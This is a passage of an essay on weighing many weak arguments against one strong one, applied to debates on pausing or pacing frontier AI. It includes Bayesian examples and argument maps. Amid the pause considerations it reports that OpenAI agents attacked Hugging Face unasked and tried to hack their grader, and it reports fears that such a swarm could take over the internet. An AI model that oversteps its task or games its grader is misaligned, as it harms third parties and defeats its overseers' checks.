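# Many weak arguments versus one strong argument in AI strategy decisions

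## One strong argument or many weak ones: the question and the terms

AI strategy is the study of how governments, companies and researchers should steer the development of artificial intelligence. Its most disputed question is how fast that development should go. Some people want a pause, which would halt the training or development of the most capable AI systems for a fixed or indefinite period. Some want pacing, which would slow capability gains so that safety work can keep up. Others want development to continue as fast as possible. No experiment can settle the question in advance, so decision-makers can only weigh conflicting considerations, which are reasons that favour one option over another.

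People commonly deal with a collection of arguments in one of two ways. One is to look for a strong argument, which would by itself move a reasonable person a long way towards its conclusion, and to follow it if it survives scrutiny. The other is to gather many weak arguments, each of which should move a reasonable person only a little, and to favour the conclusion with the most combined weight behind it. Two people with the same evidence can reach different decisions only because they differ in this habit.

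### Sinick's change of mind

In 2013 Jonah Sinick, a mathematician who had worked as a research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, published an essay about a change in how he reasoned. He had wanted to know whether reducing the risks of AI was a good use of charitable money, and had looked for a single relatively strong argument for or against. Such an argument depended on questions such as what sort of AI people will build by default. Sinick spent a long time on that question and talked to many people about it, but his answer changed often and by a lot as new evidence came in. The same thing happened on other subjects where the evidence was not clear-cut. He thought this was bad but saw no alternative, and he hoped his views would settle with time, but they didn't.

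Meanwhile he noticed that some people seemed to do better. New evidence supported what they already believed more often than it supported what he believed. When they explained themselves, they offered arguments that struck him as too weak to be worth mentioning. He gradually concluded that they were relying on many such arguments at once, drawn from independent sources, and taking whichever position the arguments collectively supported. (Sinick gave no tally of these people's hits and misses. Someone who reads all new evidence as friendly will also appear to have stable views, so the observation is suggestive at best.)

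His new thesis was that a person can be confident in a subtle judgment without any strong argument, given perhaps four to eight independent weak ones. In one example, he used six weak arguments to judge whether a degree in a quantitative subject raises earnings, and was about 90% confident that it does. With his old method, he had to rethink the whole question when he found counter-evidence that his one argument had not covered, and he tended to overlook evidence that did not fit the argument's framework. He also thought that outside mathematics and the hard sciences, arguments are often much weaker than they appear. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, drew a related contrast between "sequence thinking" and "cluster thinking".

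One reader of the essay objected that anybody can produce weak arguments for any position, whereas strong ones are rare. A side that has a strong argument will presumably use it in a debate, so hearing only weak ones is some evidence that the side has no strong one. Another reader objected that we don't choose what kind of evidence the world provides, and that if one piece is decisive, we should accept it. Both objections seem right to methodical reasoners, whether they rely on one strong argument or many weak ones, but neither addresses the case Sinick cared about, in which nobody has found a decisive piece of evidence. He worried most that the same selection effect might have produced all the weak arguments, in which case their number would add very little support.

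Sinick made a separate change at the same time that is easy to confuse with this one. He had several fairly strong arguments against the physicist Roger Penrose's views on consciousness, and in the past he would have simply concluded that Penrose was wrong. Now he still thought the views very unlikely, but he gave some weight to the fact that great physicists are often right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, found the example worrying because he thought Penrose was wrong, and making someone more sympathetic to a false view counts against a new method. Sinick answered that the point was to hedge, as people do when they wear a seat belt on a trip that will almost certainly end safely. Another reader added that nobody could judge the change without knowing Sinick's probabilities before and after it, since a move from one in a quadrillion to something larger might be an improvement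 even if Penrose is wrong.

Each habit suits certain questions. A person who relies on one argument writes out its premises, spends most of the available time on the doubtful ones, and accepts the conclusion if they hold. This works well in mathematics and on questions where one factor is far larger than the rest. For example, a physicist who asks what binds an electron to a nucleus can ignore gravity because the electrical attraction is so much stronger. Relying on one argument also gives critics something specific to dispute. A person who relies on many arguments looks for evidence from unrelated sources, gives each piece a modest weight, does the same for the other side, and accepts whichever side has the greater total. This works well when every line of evidence has a known flaw, because a new objection then removes only one line. However, the total is hard to audit, because someone can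 reach nearly any answer by slightly adjusting a dozen small weights.

### Chain, cable and hammock

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, in *Of Reasoning* (1785), distinguished demonstrative from probable reasoning. In a demonstration, every step follows by necessity, and one demonstration cannot be stronger than another. In probable reasoning, the conclusion can be false even if the premises are true. Reid wrote that any chain of reasoning supports its conclusion only as strongly as its weakest link. But probable reasoning mostly draws its strength from many arguments that lead to the same conclusion, which he compared to a rope twisted from slender filaments, none of which could bear the load alone. For example, no single argument would be enough to show that Oliver Cromwell existed, yet nobody would ask for new arguments that he did.

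Charles S. Peirce used much the same image against Descartes in *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868). On Peirce's account, Descartes replaced the medieval practice of arguing for a conclusion in many ways with a single thread of inference, which often depended on premises nobody had examined closely. Peirce wanted philosophers to start from premises they could inspect, and to trust "the multitude and variety" of their arguments more than the conclusiveness of any one. He said their reasoning should be like a cable, whose fibres can be very thin as long as they are "sufficiently numerous and intimately connected".

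Susan Haack's *From the Chain to the Cable* (2020) traces the disagreement to the models the two men had in mind, which were mathematical proof for Descartes and the successful sciences for Peirce. On this reading, much of the disagreement is about what kind of question one is facing. The cable image is misleading in one respect, because fibres gain from being bound tightly together, while arguments that rest on the same assumption all fail if that assumption fails.

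Sinick called what his better-calibrated acquaintances were doing consilience, a term from the nineteenth-century polymath William Whewell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell* describes it as a "jumping together" of separate inductions, in which a hypothesis formed to explain one class of facts also explains a class of a different kind. Whewell's model case was Newton, who inferred a force that weakens with the square of the distance from the motions of Jupiter's moons, and separately inferred the same from the motions of the planets round the sun. The same law then explained falling bodies, and later the tides, with no new assumptions. Whewell contrasted this with the theory of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning bodies give off. Its defenders could account for the weights of bodies only by assuming that phlogiston had negative weight.

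People now use "consilience" more loosely, for any agreement among independent lines of evidence. Menachem Fisch's paper *Whewell's Consilience of Inductions* shows that the original idea differs considerably from what later writers mean by it. Newton's law of gravitation entailed precise results that astronomers could check. Six rough reasons to think that a policy is wise are much weaker evidence, even if we call their agreement consilience. Both cases still rely on the argument that it would be an improbable coincidence for a false hypothesis to fit so many different kinds of fact. Klodian Coko finds this argument in several nineteenth-century authors, including John Herschel.

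A more recent version comes from the economist Robin Hanson's debate with fellow economist Bryan Caplan about how far to trust intuition. In *Ignorance About Intuitions*, Hanson pictured Caplan's view as a long metal chain fixed to solid ground at only one end. Each further link of reasoning mainly adds error, so a sensible person stays close to the few intuitions that feel most certain. Hanson pictured his own view as a large hammock, its strings tied to hundreds of leaves on invisible trees. He could not trust any one leaf much, but he could stay aloft by tying each string to many others and mending the ones that broke. He admitted that he had little evidence for preferring the hammock, and was not sure that anyone had data on whether people who rely more on intuition hold more accurate beliefs. Choosing between the two pictures requires a way to measure how much an argument is worth.

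### Odds, likelihood ratios and independence

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely a claim is to be true. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is therefore equivalent to odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4.

The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Whewell had the idea without the number when he wrote that a successful prediction is "nothing strange" if the theory is true and "quite unaccountable" if it is not. A form of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, connects the two quantities:

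new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a man wants to borrow a ladder one evening and wonders whether his neighbour is at home. The numbers here are invented. She is in on one evening in five, so he starts with odds of 1 to 4 that she is home. He then looks and listens for signs of whether she is in.

| What he notices | Probability if she is in | Probability if she is out | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards |
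|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her car is in the drive | 80% | 20% | 4 | 1 to 1 |
| A lamp is lit | 60% | 30% | 2 | 2 to 1 |
| A radio is playing | 60% | 30% | 2 | 4 to 1 |

Odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 80%. No single clue is close to proof, since she sometimes takes the train and sometimes leaves the lamp on, but together the clues have raised his estimate from 20% to 80%.

He can add instead of multiplying if he uses log odds, the logarithm of the odds. In base 2, each unit is a doubling of the odds, and zero is even odds. He starts at −2, the car adds 2, and the lamp and the radio add 1 each, which leaves him at +2. Evidence against the claim would be a negative number. The stronger an argument is, the further its number is from zero, and weighing the arguments means adding these numbers.

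The addition is correct only if the clues are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, learning one clue gives us no information about the other. Such clues can still be correlated overall. Over a year the lamp and the radio will often be on together, but if that is only because she switches on both when she is in, the addition is still correct. It is wrong if they go together for some other reason. If both run off one timer plug, for example, neither is ever on without the other, so the man who has seen the lamp learns nothing from the radio. Given the lamp, the radio's likelihood ratio is 1, so it adds zero, and he should have stopped at odds of 2 to 1, or 67%.

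Peirce, in *The Probability of Induction* (1878), described this additive scale and then posed a puzzle about it. In the procedure he called balancing reasons, we add up the force of the arguments for a claim and subtract the force of the arguments against it. Suppose someone takes a bean at random from a bag of black and white beans and hides it under a thimble. We try to guess its colour by drawing other beans, putting each one back. The first twenty are all black, so we become fairly sure that the hidden bean is black too. After 2,000 draws, we have seen 1,010 black beans and 990 white, so the chance that the hidden bean is black is now about even. But black still leads by twenty, so by balancing reasons we should be exactly as confident as we were after the first twenty draws.

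Peirce took this as an objection to treating probability as a degree of belief. A narrower diagnosis is that the draws are not conditionally independent given the colour of the hidden bean. Knowing that colour still leaves the mixture in the bag uncertain, so each draw is evidence about the mixture and hence about the other draws. If every mixture is equally likely at the start, one black draw alone has a likelihood ratio of 2. Treating twenty black draws as independent then gives odds of more than a million to one, when the correct odds are 21 to 1.

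Peirce also concluded from the bag that one number cannot express a state of belief. Two draws, one black and one white, suggest an even chance, and so do a thousand draws that split evenly, but after a thousand draws the next few beans will hardly change the estimate. He wanted a second number to show how much knowledge the first was based on. A related idea is robustness, or how likely a conclusion is to survive more information and a better model. Sinick's early views on AI had very little robustness.

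### Why AI strategy makes the problem acute

Decisions about the speed of AI development are closer to the two draws than to the thousand, because a society makes them once. There is no long run of similar choices over which errors might cancel, and since a society can't live through the same decade both with and without a pause, people who reasoned badly may never find out. Close precedents are also few, so people can't count how often a given sign went with a good outcome, the way the man with the ladder could in principle count evenings. They have to judge the likelihood ratios, and careful people judge them differently. The arguments on each side also seem similar in weight. More time may let safety research catch up, but restraint by careful developers may give careless ones the lead. Someone looking for one strong argument can find a candidate for either answer, and may settle on the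 first one they find. Adding up the weak arguments instead is likely to give a total near zero on the log scale, where a single misjudged weight or unnoticed timer plug is enough to reverse the answer.

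## Listing the options and the considerations on each side

When the reasons for and against a policy nearly balance, two people can also reach opposite conclusions because they have different policies in mind. In 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate on whether to pause AI. All the participants thought AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world. *Pause For Thought* (2023), a summary of the debate by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes them as disagreeing about both what a pause was and whether it would help. David Manheim, a participant who wanted strong regulation, wrote afterwards that many opponents were against something different from what supporters were proposing.

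### Six ways to slow down

Alexander sorted the positions into several kinds of pause, and people have since proposed others. In the table, "frontier" models are the most capable at a given time, and "compute" means computing power.

| Option | What stops | Who has to act | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Training of frontier models | AI companies, together | After a fixed time, such as six months |
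| Surgical pause | Training of frontier models, just before they become dangerous | The leading company or country | Shortly before rivals catch up |
| Regulatory pause | Training of frontier models | Governments | When a regulator is ready to test new models |
| Waiting period | Use of a new model for AI research | Each company, by choice or by law | After a set time, such as 60 to 90 days |
| Research compute cap | AI research beyond a set amount of compute | Companies, under a common rule | When the rule changes |
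| International halt | Frontier training in all the countries that sign | The United States, China and others | No fixed date |

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that thousands of people signed in 2023, called for the simple pause. Yet the debate's organisers could not find one participant to defend it. Most people thought companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big model anyway, so the pause might stop nothing. Afterwards, nothing would have changed except that chips would be faster and any rival who had ignored the pause would be closer.

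The surgical pause is meant to come just before dangerous AI arrives, because alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, goes better with advanced models to experiment on. If a rival is two years behind, the pause can last slightly less than two years. But possibly nobody will know when the danger is near or how long the lead is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no enforcement and ends by itself once a competitor catches up. However, he estimates that the present lead, whoever holds it, is a few months.

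Manheim favoured a regulatory pause, with an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration that would readily approve small models and test frontier ones for abilities such as hacking or copying themselves. Holly Elmore, who organises protests against AI companies, objected that Alexander had taken the distinction between a mere pause and a regulatory one from opponents of a pause. Campaigners like her mostly want one long pause in which alignment research succeeds and governments write good rules, or at least nobody builds anything fatal.

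The waiting period comes from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help improve later ones. Anthropic promised to wait 14 days, as an experiment. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland welcomes waiting periods but wants longer ones, along with caps on research compute. He prefers caps to another of Amodei's ideas, blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching gains in safety. He expects that officials would have to make contested judgments about which models to block.

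Calls for a halt vary too. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called in November 2026 for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. As Constantin reported in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (2026), he would exempt narrow systems such as the protein model AlphaFold and let companies keep selling access to their existing models. Lifland wants the United States to pause its AI research before negotiating with China, partly to show that it is serious. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

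International agreements can also be much more limited than a halt. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes how Amodei ranks possible deals by difficulty. The easiest is a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Shared tests before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

### Twelve considerations

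The case for slowing down includes these six:

1. Safety work takes time. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues that developers will fail if they cannot learn to make the next generation of systems safe before they build it. He thinks this holds even if AI does most of the safety research.
2. Things have already gone wrong. Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do, and tried to hack the program that graded them. He thinks that a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could have caused a catastrophe.
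3. AI is speeding up AI research. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that progress had been drastically faster since about that summer, mainly for this reason. Unchecked, he fears, it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.
4. The public should have a say. Amodei counts extra time for public deliberation as a plain gain. Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, also welcomes deliberate pacing, and insists that a handful of organisations must not control it, according to Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*.
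5. Commercial competition rewards haste. Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), calls a race between unregulated companies for customers and investors a recipe for the worst outcomes. He does not trust the industry to set its own pace either.
6. Nobody knows where the danger begins. Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing from 90 to 50 km/h would not be enough, and the driver has to stop.

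Six considerations on the other side are:

1. Rival states could take the lead. Amodei holds that authoritarian governments must not build powerful AI first. A pause that only democracies observe would help them do so.
2. Delay costs lives. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a safe and very capable AI might cure. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.
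3. Capability may jump when a pause ends. Chips go on improving during a pause, so companies could afterwards make several years' progress at once, an effect known as compute overhang. Nora Belrose made this part of her case against pausing in the 2023 debate, since researchers would have little chance to study a sudden jump.
4. A temporary ban may never end. Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), recalls that Germany's moratorium on nuclear energy in 2011 was meant to last three months and became part of a complete phase-out.
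5. Enforcement may require mass surveillance. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, told Hendrycks that a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".
6. Companies already have reasons to be careful. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg says that each laboratory faces significant liability for harm and can set its own safe pace. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, says that market forces are enough.

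Amodei appears on both lists, as anyone who has thought about the question for long probably would. Naming the people who give a reason lets us check that we have stated it fairly, but doesn't add weight to it. Some of these people have money at stake. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, called for everyone to slow down, and Huang's customers would buy fewer chips during a halt. These interests justify checking their premises, but not removing their reasons from the lists.

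How much each consideration matters depends on the option. Suppose the United States passes a law requiring a 60-day waiting period. Training continues, so little unused progress builds up, and customers can use the new model in the meantime, so they lose little from the delay. Inspectors have to monitor only a few companies' research, not the public. The worry about rival states remains, and 60 days leaves little time for alignment work. In Häggström's analogy, the driver has barely braked. Under an indefinite international halt, the benefits lost to delay, the sudden jump in capabilities when the halt ends, and the risk of a permanent ban all matter far more. The worry about rival states, however, shrinks if China has signed and inspectors can verify that it complies. Counting every reason against "a pause" as a reason against the waiting period would therefore overstate the case against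 it.

Bostrom's numbers for the cost of delay show the same thing. He considers only people now alive, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. A safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would raise that to about 1,400 years by holding everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, an immediate launch gives people more expected years than no launch at all when

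(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. But the comparison is with never launching, so it counts heavily against a permanent ban and says little about a short pause. When Bostrom lets the risk fall as safety work advances, waiting can pay, typically for less than ten years.

Carlsmith also gives weight to future generations. He assumes a death rate of about 0.75% a year and a 0.1% yearly risk that something other than AI destroys humanity's future. On those figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this would be quite easy for at least some years. Both calculations depend on how fast safety work reduces the risk, and nobody has measured that.

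How much weight to give the worry about rival states depends on what we expect the rival to do. Carlsmith gives an example with made-up numbers, in which the chance of extinction is 50% if your country rushes and builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is going to rush, you do better to rush as well. If the rival holds back, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, so you have good reason to hold back too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each player does best to cooperate if it expects the other to. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does. Carlsmith adds that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush anyway, in which case the example no longer applies.

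The permanent ban and the surveillance state are connected. Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance of a legal restriction that delays advanced AI by more than ten years, with no predictable end. He reasoned that nobody can prove a new system safe, so a pause that lasts until there is proof would keep being extended. He also argued that such a ban would be very hard to maintain. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, so even if a ban raised the cost of hardware by 1,000%, about a decade of progress might cancel the effect. Keeping the ban in place for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. An opponent can fairly list both early collapse and permanence as possible outcomes. But a ban can't do both, so the opponent should later weight each outcome by its probability instead of counting both in full.

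### How Amodei's view changed

Amodei's September essay explains why he came to support slowing down. He thought it made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. Studying their alignment was, he wrote, like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By 2026 the models had become worth studying, and he believed an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. The speed-up in AI research and the Hugging Face attack then convinced him the matter was urgent. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet.

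So the consideration about time for safety work was available to him all along, but he changed his mind about whether there was something useful to do with that time. Not everyone agreed with his assessment in 2023. Alexander asked a few alignment researchers that year, and they told him they were still busy with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. That is a small sample, but it suggests that a list compiled in 2023 should have included time for safety work.

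The essay proposed pacing and explicitly distinguished it from halting. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, and companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits. Governments would then seek a deal with authoritarian states. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support.

In November Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. His conclusion depends on the last reason, since he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international deal. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second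 Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), complains that Amodei asserts that good choices can make the risks very small but doesn't argue for it. Mowshowitz and Amodei largely agree about China, and both think that the United States has other ways to hold it back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. So for Amodei, the worry about rival states is a reason not to stop but only a weak reason not to slow down.

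It also helps to separate arguments that a pause is infeasible from arguments that it is undesirable. Alexander observed that most arguments that a pause is impossible are not arguments against trying for one. A government can open negotiations and sign a treaty only if enough other governments do. The claim that China will never agree is then a reason not to pause alone, but it is only a weak reason not to negotiate, unless the talks themselves create pressure to sign a bad treaty.

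### How a list becomes one-sided

Bostrom's paper also lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, and mentions a couple of good side effects. Each of the fourteen is plausible, but an equally able writer could probably find as many ways going ahead might backfire, and a reader who saw only one of these lists would form a strong impression.

This is the earlier objection to Sinick, that anyone can produce weak arguments for any position. One reader of his essay pointed out that it is just as easy to dismiss the other side's weak arguments, and that the people around us make this worse. Someone who lives among supporters of one party hears many weak arguments for its policies and few against. The reader suggested that such a person would do better to ignore the number of arguments and compare only the best one on each side.

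A likelihood ratio measures how much the number of arguments on each side should change someone's mind. Suppose Ana, a civil servant, works among people who want a pause in AI development, and has heard ten arguments for it and two against. If her colleagues would have come up with about ten whether or not a pause was wise, the count has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change her view. The arguments may still be good, but she has to judge that from their content.

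Sinick accepted that selection and hidden dependence were serious weaknesses, and thought that people should use both methods together. He had meant for people to list the weak arguments on both sides and consider them together, rather than choose a position and then collect support for it. When the stakes are high, he thought they should also ask people who disagree with them for arguments. He didn't think a lopsided list proves bias, because a true claim will usually have more and better arguments for it. When he invited arguments against his example about quantitative degrees, nobody offered any beyond the objections he had already discussed.

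Another reader doubted that our chance of finding an argument for a claim depends more on whether the claim is true than on whether we believe it. Sinick replied that we can ask what the world would look like if the claim were true, make four to eight independent predictions, and check them. This is his best answer, because the predictions can turn out to be wrong. The method works well for a question about earnings, but the claim that a pause would be wise yields few predictions that anyone can check in time. Some of its premises are easier to check. For example, we can look at past cases to see whether temporary moratoria tend to become permanent, and Barnett's own cases are mixed. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, whereas the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground turned into a treaty that is still in force.

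The participants in the 2023 debate all took the danger seriously, so a list drawn only from their essays would probably leave out Zuckerberg's view, shared by many people in business and government, that companies have enough reason to be careful. The participants also rarely answered one another, and by Alexander's account most posted a manifesto and then left the debate.

### Making a fair list

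These steps follow from Sinick's reply and from the confusion over the word "pause":

1. Write the option as a full sentence that states what stops, who has to act and when it ends. Write the alternative next to it. In late 2026 the alternative to a new law is not full speed, since Anthropic has already promised a 14-day waiting period.
2. Spend the same number of hours on each side, some of them with people who hold the view. Equal effort may still produce unequal lists. Padding the shorter one would throw away what the difference can tell us.
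3. Give no scores until both lists are complete. Someone who has already scored five reasons for a pause has an answer to defend, and is likely to search less hard for reasons against it.
4. Stop when new sources only repeat reasons that are already there.
5. Merge duplicates, meaning entries that describe the same harm or benefit arising in much the same way.

Merging related entries reduces Bostrom's list from fourteen to about ten. Three entries describe work moving to less careful groups, whether in other countries, in the military under a national-security exemption, or in secret programmes run by states that cheat. Two describe warnings losing credibility, either because a pause came too early or because nobody paused and nothing happened. Two more concern a political backlash. The exact number left depends on how finely we divide the entries, which is one more reason not to count arguments.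 The remaining entries can still rely on the same premise, which a list cannot show.

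## Drawing the arguments as a map

An argument map is a diagram of which claims support or attack which others, and it can show which considerations rely on the same premise. Each claim has its own box, with the conclusion at the top. Lines join the conclusion to the reasons and objections below it, which can have reasons and objections of their own. The claims at the bottom are the ones the mapmaker accepts without further argument.

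### Premises and reasons

The hardest part of mapping an argument is deciding which claims belong together. In *Argument maps improve critical thinking* (2004), Charles Twardy, who taught a course based on mapping at the University of Melbourne, gives the example of an argument that Socrates is mortal because he is human. This premise supports the conclusion only if all humans are mortal, so the two premises form one reason, which fails if either is false. The most common mistake in the class, which even very bright students made, was to draw them as two separate reasons, as if one could support the conclusion even if the other were false.

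By contrast, the car and the lamp in the earlier example are separate reasons to think the neighbour is at home. If the lamp turns out to be on a timer, the car is still a reason to think so.

People also leave out premises because their own minds fill the gaps. Twardy's colleague Neil Thomason devised two rules for finding them. The "rabbit rule" requires every meaningful term in the conclusion to appear in each reason, since a conclusion about rabbits can't follow from a reason that doesn't mention them. The "holding hands" rule requires every meaningful term in a premise to appear again, either in another premise of the same reason or in the conclusion. Twardy applies the rabbit rule to an imaginary editorial's argument that Australia should open safe injecting rooms for heroin users because such rooms reduce deaths. The missing premises are that the rooms have no other serious drawbacks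 and, if the evidence comes from abroad, that Australia is relevantly similar to the countries that have tried them.

An objection goes under the particular claim it attacks, so "China will never sign" belongs under the claim that an international halt is feasible.

### A small map of the slowing question

Suppose someone argues that the United States should make its AI companies slow their capability gains for two years, and supports this by pointing out that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Slowing appears in the conclusion but not in the reason, so under the rabbit rule the argument needs another premise. The obvious one is that companies would use the extra time to find out what went wrong and fix it. Several other reasons for the slowdown have similar gaps.

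| Reason | Its own premise | The premise that completes it |
|---|---|---|
| For: safety research | Developers cannot yet make the next generation of AI safe | Researchers would use the extra time well |
| For: past incidents | AI agents have already attacked other systems | Companies would use the extra time well |
| For: public say | People should help decide how AI changes their lives | Voters and governments would use the extra time well |
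| Against: authoritarian lead | It would be very bad if an authoritarian state built powerful AI first | Rivals would not slow |
| Against: work moves abroad | Money and researchers go where there are no limits | Rivals would not slow |
| Against: no time gained | A dangerous AI built anywhere threatens everyone | Rivals would not slow |

All three reasons given here for slowing down depend on the assumption that somebody would use the extra time well. Amodei doubted that assumption in 2023 but had accepted it by 2026. All three reasons against slowing down depend on the assumption that rivals would carry on. A map can show each assumption as one box, with lines to the reasons that depend on it. Arguments that share a premise have less combined weight than the same number of unrelated ones.

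The mapmaker still has to decide how finely to divide each premise. Researchers might use two extra years well even if Congress wasted them, so a single box for "the extra time would be used well" makes the three reasons look more dependent on each other than they are. Three unconnected boxes would make them look too independent, because one cause could undermine all three. For example, commercial pressure might lead companies to move their best safety researchers to new products and to lobby against new rules.

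The premise about rivals also affects other parts of the map. If rivals carry on, the useful extra time lasts only about as long as the American lead, which weakens every reason for slowing. Bostrom's argument against slowing, that people will die because of the delay, is also weaker if another country would develop the cures anyway and share them. An opponent of slowing who expects rivals to race ahead should therefore count only some of the lives lost to delay.

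### Large maps of AI risk

Researchers have built much larger maps, mostly of whether AI will cause a catastrophe, which is only part of the question of whether to slow down. One came from the Modelling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project, which David Manheim, the advocate of a regulatory pause, described in a series of posts in 2021. The thesis chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* reproduces a diagram from the project. The model weights two estimates of the risk, one from a chain of premises by Carlsmith and the other from outside comparisons.

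MTAIR's software, Analytica, works with quantities. Suppose one person argues from the size of the human brain that we already have enough computing power for human-level AI. Another replies that training an AI is more like evolving a brain than running one, so the necessary computing power is 30 years away. An ordinary argument map would show the reply as an attack on the first argument. A quantitative model can work out what each argument implies about when advanced AI will arrive, but it is less good at showing that the two arguments conflict.

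Drawing such models by hand is slow, and MTAIR's successor, AMTAIR, is meant to automate the work. Its software identifies a text's main claims, the links between them, the unstated assumptions and the author's expressions of doubt. It then turns this map into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each box is a claim or event and arrows run from it to the ones it directly affects. Each box has a table giving its probability for every combination of outcomes in the boxes that point to it.

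*Context and Theoretical Foundations* illustrates this with wet grass. The probability of rain is 20%. The probability that the grass is wet is 99% if it rains and the sprinkler is on, 80% if it only rains, 90% if only the sprinkler is on, and 1% otherwise. Another table gives the probability that the sprinkler is on when it rains and when it doesn't. We find the probability of any complete set of answers, such as rain, no sprinkler and wet grass, by multiplying one entry from each table. We can also use the network to infer the chance of rain from wet grass, or to ask what would happen if someone turned the sprinkler on. In principle, we could also ask what would happen to the risk if a government slowed AI development.

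A Bayesian network handles shared premises well, since one box can have arrows to many others. But the tables grow quickly. A claim that depends on five yes-or-no questions needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of answers. Carlsmith's argument suits the method because he gave a number for every premise. Few writers do, so someone else usually has to supply the missing ones. The arrows also can't form a loop, but the same chapter stresses that AI policy is full of feedback. For example, a technical standard might change what researchers work on, which would then change the competition between companies. To include that feedback, a modeller would have to copy the boxes for each successive year.

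A team at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, left the numbers to the reader. Herrington (2026), in *We made a map of the doom debate*, describes a tree that splits possible futures into two groups at each branch. The reader first chooses a danger, such as human extinction, and a period, such as 30 years. The first branch divides futures in which AI makes the danger more likely (A) from all the others (not A). The reader then gives the probability of each group and the probability of the danger (E) within it, and the website calculates

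P(E) = P(A) × P(E given A) + P(not A) × P(E given not A)

Later branches split on whether one AI or several cause most of the danger, whether a single dangerous AI has any internal model of the harm it is causing, and whether it expects that harm. The team had barely considered AIs that mean well but make catastrophic mistakes, and building the tree led them to think such cases much more likely.

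The website can also compare two people's numbers to find their cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's conclusion. In Herrington's example, one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% in futures with several dangerous AIs, and another puts it at 15%. If the first person accepted 15%, their overall estimate would rise by only 2.2 percentage points, because they give such futures a probability of about 44%. Agreeing on one branch can also move two people's totals further apart. This happens when the person with the higher total has the lower estimate on that branch and raises it to match the other person's.

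The team wanted a structure that people could accept whatever their views, so they used only mathematical statements. As a result, the tree doesn't record the reasons for people's estimates. Two people can learn that they disagree about futures with several AIs, but not why. Readers of the post complained that it leaves out how fast AI will improve, whether current alignment methods will keep working, and whether governments will take the danger seriously. One said that his estimate depended mostly on how hard alignment is and whether there will be a strong treaty banning dangerous AI, since a treaty would allow time for more safety research. His reasoning again relies on the shared premise about time. If alignment is hard, the danger rises in many branches at once, but the reader has to remember to raise each number by hand. The site also lets people enter ranges, and its recommended setting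 varies them independently. If the same mistake affects several ranges, the final range will be too narrow.

### Where the two sides diverge

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) looked for the premises that people disagree about. They used more than 400 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which has long interviews with AI researchers, executives and critics. Two language models separately broke each speaker's argument into premises, and a third compared the results and produced a final version. The models also filled in unstated premises, on the assumption that each speaker was trying to be coherent.

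The premises were sorted into five types: factual claims, forecasts, causal claims, value judgments and definitions. "Crime has risen by 5%" is a factual claim, and a statement about what crime will be next year is a forecast. "More police patrols reduce crime" is a causal claim, and "Public safety matters more than privacy" is a value judgment.

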